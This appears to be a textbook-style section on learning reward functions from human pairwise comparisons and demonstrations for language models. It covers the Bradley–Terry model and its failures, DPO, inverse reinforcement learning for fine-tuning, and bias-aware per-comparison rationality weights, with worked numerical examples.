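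## Applying the model to comparisons and language models

An observer can get cleaner evidence by choosing two options, showing them to someone and asking which is better. Companies use such comparisons to train language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They ask annotators to compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, then fit a reward function to the annotators' choices. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to give answers with a high reward, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

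The usual model of the annotators' choices is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. In the general scheme of Jeon and colleagues, it is the Boltzmann formula with two options:

P(A over B) = exp(βr(A)) / [exp(βr(A)) + exp(βr(B))]

In a comparison, unlike a demonstration, the observer wrote the list of options.

### How comparisons can contradict the model

Suppose annotators prefer answer A to B 70% of the time, and B to C 70% of the time. At β = 1, each reward gap is ln(7/3), or 0.85, so the gap between A and C must be 1.69. This gives odds of (7/3)², or 5.4 to 1, so the model predicts that annotators prefer A to C 84.5% of the time. If they prefer A to C only 70% of the time, no reward function fits all three rates. With equally many comparisons of each pair, the best fit predicts 64% for A over B, 64% for B over C and 76% for A over C.

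Comparisons can contradict the model because the same answer appears in several pairs and must have the same reward in all of them. With n answers, only n − 1 rewards are free, because adding a constant to every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged. But there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, each with its own probability. Ten answers give 9 free rewards and 45 probabilities, so the probabilities must satisfy 36 equations. If the reward is unrestricted, demonstrations in one environment don't have to satisfy any such equations.

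This test needs overlapping pairs and many comparisons of each pair. If a dataset has only one pair of answers for each prompt, an unrestricted reward can match every probability. In the example, the difference between 70% and 84.5% is about 2.2 standard errors with 100 comparisons of each pair, but about one with 20.

Comparisons that fit the Bradley–Terry model can still contain a systematic mistake. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) cites many papers showing that maximum likelihood recovers the true parameters when the data follow the model. But if every annotator overrates long answers by a fixed amount per word, the data still fit the model, and the recovered rewards include the bias.

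### Cycles and disagreements

No reward function fits cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that people can have such preferences when different attributes dominate different comparisons. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) points out that groups can have them even if each member is consistent. Suppose one annotator ranks the answers A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. The group then prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two votes to one.

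If the dataset has equally many comparisons of each pair, the best fit gives all three answers the same reward, as if nobody had a preference. If it leaves out the pair A and C, the model fits the remaining comparisons perfectly but predicts that A beats C 80% of the time, when C wins two votes out of three.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes an alternative, the general preference model, which gives a score to each pair of answers instead of a reward to each answer. The score changes sign when the answers swap places, and it can represent cycles. But a cycle has no best answer for the language model to learn. One approach is to treat training as a two-player game in which each player tries to give the answer that annotators prefer. In the example, the equilibrium is to give each answer a third of the time.

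Disagreement among annotators can violate the Bradley–Terry model without producing a cycle. Suppose half of the annotators value A at 2 more than B and B at 2 more than C, while the other half are indifferent. Each annotator follows the model with β = 1. Together, they prefer A to B 69% of the time, B to C 69% of the time and A to C 74% of the time. If a single Bradley–Terry model described their combined choices, the first two figures would imply 83% for the third.

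Annotators' groups also can't be identified from pairwise data. If half the annotators rank the answers A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, every comparison splits evenly. Every comparison also splits evenly if half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B, even though B is now the favourite of half the annotators instead of none. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports a proof that telling such populations apart requires rankings of three or more answers.

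### Direct preference optimisation

The log-policy reward, which fits any behaviour in a single environment, has a close relative that is useful with comparisons. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use it to train a language model without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. They start from the usual goal of RLHF, which is to maximise the expected value of

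r(x,y) − (1/β) ln[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, π is the policy being trained and π₀ is a fixed reference policy, normally the language model before this stage. In this formula, β describes how strongly the trained policy follows the reward, and the annotators' own β is fixed at 1. Rafailov and colleagues use the symbol β for the reciprocal. The best policy has the same form as Ortega and Braun's model of costly deliberation:

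π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(βr(x,y)) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Rearranging gives the reward:

r(x,y) = (1/β) ln[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + (1/β) ln Z(x)

The first term is the log-policy reward measured relative to the reference policy. Calculating Z(x) would require a sum over every possible answer, but Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. The language model can therefore be trained directly on the comparisons, by adjusting π until the differences in the first term match the annotators' choices. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, this form can represent every reward function up to a term that depends only on the prompt.

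The trained policy needn't choose answers as often as annotators prefer them. Suppose there are two possible answers, A and B, the reference policy gives A a third of the time, and annotators prefer A 70% of the time. At β = 1, the trained policy gives A 54% of the time. At β = 10, which is 0.1 in Rafailov and colleagues' notation, it gives B about once in 2,400 answers.

Direct preference optimisation has the same limits as the Bradley–Terry model. It can't reproduce cyclic preferences, or a case with three answers where the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the first beats the third, each 70% of the time. An unrestricted policy can also overfit badly if each pair appears only once in the dataset, because it can always raise the likelihood of the data by making the winner more probable relative to the loser.

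Self-play fine-tuning turns demonstrations into comparisons by treating each demonstration as preferred to the language model's own answer. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) connects this method to the adversarial training of policy and classifier in GAIL.

### Inferring rewards from written answers

Supervised fine-tuning, the standard way to train a language model on good answers, is behavioural cloning. It raises the probability of each next token (a word or part of a word) in those answers. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe text generation as a decision process in which the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition adds that token to the text. The transitions are known and deterministic, so only the reward is unknown. *From r to Q* (2024)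 proves that reward functions and optimal Q-functions correspond one-to-one in this setting.

An unrestricted reward adds nothing to the cloned policy, so any improvement over cloning must come from a restriction or penalty on the reward, or from how the program trains with it.

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested a penalty. They rewrote the IQ-Learn objective so that training minimises the average of

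−ln π(a|s) + λ[ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γv(s′)]²

over the demonstrations. The first term is the loss for cloning. The expression in square brackets is the reward implied by the policy and the values v, so the second term penalises large rewards. At λ = 0, the method is plain imitation.

On English-to-German translation, the penalty improved the BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, by up to 2.16 points over cloning. The method also did better on summaries and school mathematics, often with more varied answers, and it overfitted less on small datasets. One version also trained on the language model's own outputs. For summaries, its inferred rewards had a correlation of 0.64 with a measure of overlap with the reference text, compared with −0.05 for rewards from plain imitation. For mathematics, their correlation with correct answers was only 0.17.

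GAIL was harder to use. The language model could avoid negative rewards by ending its answer immediately, and with positive rewards it often wrote until it reached the length limit. This is a practical example of the problem caused by the constant that inference leaves undetermined in a reward.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) attributes the advantage over cloning to cloning's errors compounding as an answer gets longer. Wulfmeier and colleagues did find larger gains on datasets with longer answers. But training on the language model's own outputs, which should help it recover from errors, barely improved accuracy. Foster and colleagues' guarantee for cloning also counts against this explanation.

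*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) instead offers the explanation that checking an answer is often simpler than producing one. If a network can learn a simple reward from few examples, reinforcement learning can search for answers that earn it. This depends on training favouring simple rewards. Otherwise, a reward class as large as the policy class should take as much data to learn as the policy class.

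Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, use the equivalence between cloning and IQ-Learn without a penalty to extract a reward from supervised fine-tuning. Each token's reward is its log-probability under the fully trained model minus its log-probability under a copy saved halfway through training. Further reinforcement learning with this reward produced answers that a GPT-4o judge preferred to the fine-tuned model's 55% to 67% of the time, across four language models and three benchmarks.

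Subtracting the halfway copy's log-probabilities was essential. With the log-policy reward alone, the win rate fell to between 40% and 51%, because log-probabilities are never positive and every extra token lowers the total. With the subtraction, the reward favours tokens that became more probable in the second half of training, so it reinforces changes that training was already making. Although this improved the win rate, it doesn't establish that the reward describes what the writers wanted.

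### Learning to reason from answers alone

Imitation is harder when the examples contain final answers without the reasoning behind them, because calculating an answer's probability would mean summing over every line of reasoning that could lead to it. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) avoids this sum with RARO, which trains a language model both to write answers and to pick the expert's answer out of a pair. The model can also call the pair a tie, which keeps training stable once its answers are as good as the expert's.

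RARO beat the best other method without an automatic checker by 13.7 percentage points on Countdown, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24, and by 8.2 points on harder mathematics. Its win rate against expert poems, as judged by GPT-5, was 19.1 points higher than the best such method's.

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* reports stronger results with a separate language model as judge. The reward is the judge's estimate of the probability that an answer came from the reference set. With a capable enough judge and enough training, this method matched reinforcement learning with an exact correctness check on multiplication, a programming version of Countdown and a chemistry task. In the programming task, a judge with 32 billion parameters led to better results than the exact check after 4,000 training steps, although this run was longer than those it was compared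 with.

The reference answers for these tasks are correct, so imitating them well requires answering correctly. The same method also wrote abstracts for grant proposals, which scientists found harder to distinguish from real ones than abstracts by leading language models. This shows that the method imitates real abstracts well, but it doesn't show whether the proposals were good.

A judge can also learn the wrong difference between the two sets of answers. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that training a judge only to separate expert reasoning from the language model's own encourages it to rely on style. Its remedy is to label the language model's reasoning as good when it reaches the expert's answer, and to add errors to some expert reasoning and label it as bad, so that the judge can't use style to tell which reasoning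 is good.

### A separate β for each comparison

Annotators' systematic mistakes are a problem for comparisons too. In a famous experiment, people read about Linda, a bright philosophy graduate concerned with social justice. Most judged it more probable that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she is a bank teller, which is impossible. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, try to keep such mistakes out of the reward by setting β separately for each comparison:

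β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

D is a language model's estimate of the probability that the annotator's chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply β falls. For the larger of the two datasets, k was 30 and θ was 0.4, so β is 0.95 when D is 0.3 and 0.05 when D is 0.5.

The smaller dataset, BRU, has 205 questions covering eight biases, including anchoring, the gambler's fallacy and the sunk cost fallacy. The larger one, CogBias, has about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases. Each question offered a correct answer and a biased one. Horter and colleagues simulated the annotators' labels, usually with three labels for the biased answer to every one for the correct answer. They fitted a reward model to these labels and used it to train a language model. The table gives the share of correct answers on CogBias:

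| Biased labels for each correct label | β fixed at 1 | β set for each comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Before this training, the language model was right 42.4% of the time. Other fixed values of β and random values did as badly as β = 1. On BRU, the method reached 49.2%, compared with 9% to 10% for a fixed β. The method's score was 8.3 points higher than the model's score before training, but the difference wasn't statistically significant with only 21 test questions. Performance on an unrelated test of truthfulness didn't change significantly.

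A fixed β can't solve the problem because three labels in four favour the biased answer, so the best fit gives that answer the higher reward at any positive β. If β is instead 0.95 for the correct labels and 0.05 for the biased ones, the best fit gives the correct answer a reward 2.6 higher than the biased answer's. With three biased labels for each correct one, the correct answer gets the higher reward whenever β for the correct labels is more than three times β for the biased ones.

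The judge sets these values of β according to which answer looks biased, so β acts as a weight on each label. It doesn't describe how a person chooses, because at a gap of 2.6 the formula gives a 92% chance of choosing the correct answer and a 47% chance of choosing the biased one, which add up to 139%. When Horter and colleagues based β only on whether the question invited a bias, the share of correct answers on BRU was 9.4%, no better than with a fixed β.

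The method therefore depends heavily on the judge. On CogBias, the judge identified the more biased answer 82.2% of the time, after a correction based on 20 labelled examples for each bias. Results improved by over 80 percentage points on the 21 biases that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most one point on the four that it detected with less than 55% accuracy. Comparing the method with a reward model trained on the judge's verdicts alone would show how much the annotators' labels contribute.

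Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism. They defend the method by limiting it to biases that psychologists have long studied. This defence works best for questions like the one about Linda, where probability theory settles the answer. If an annotator prefers a warm reply to a blunt one, the judge has no such standard for deciding whether to lower β.
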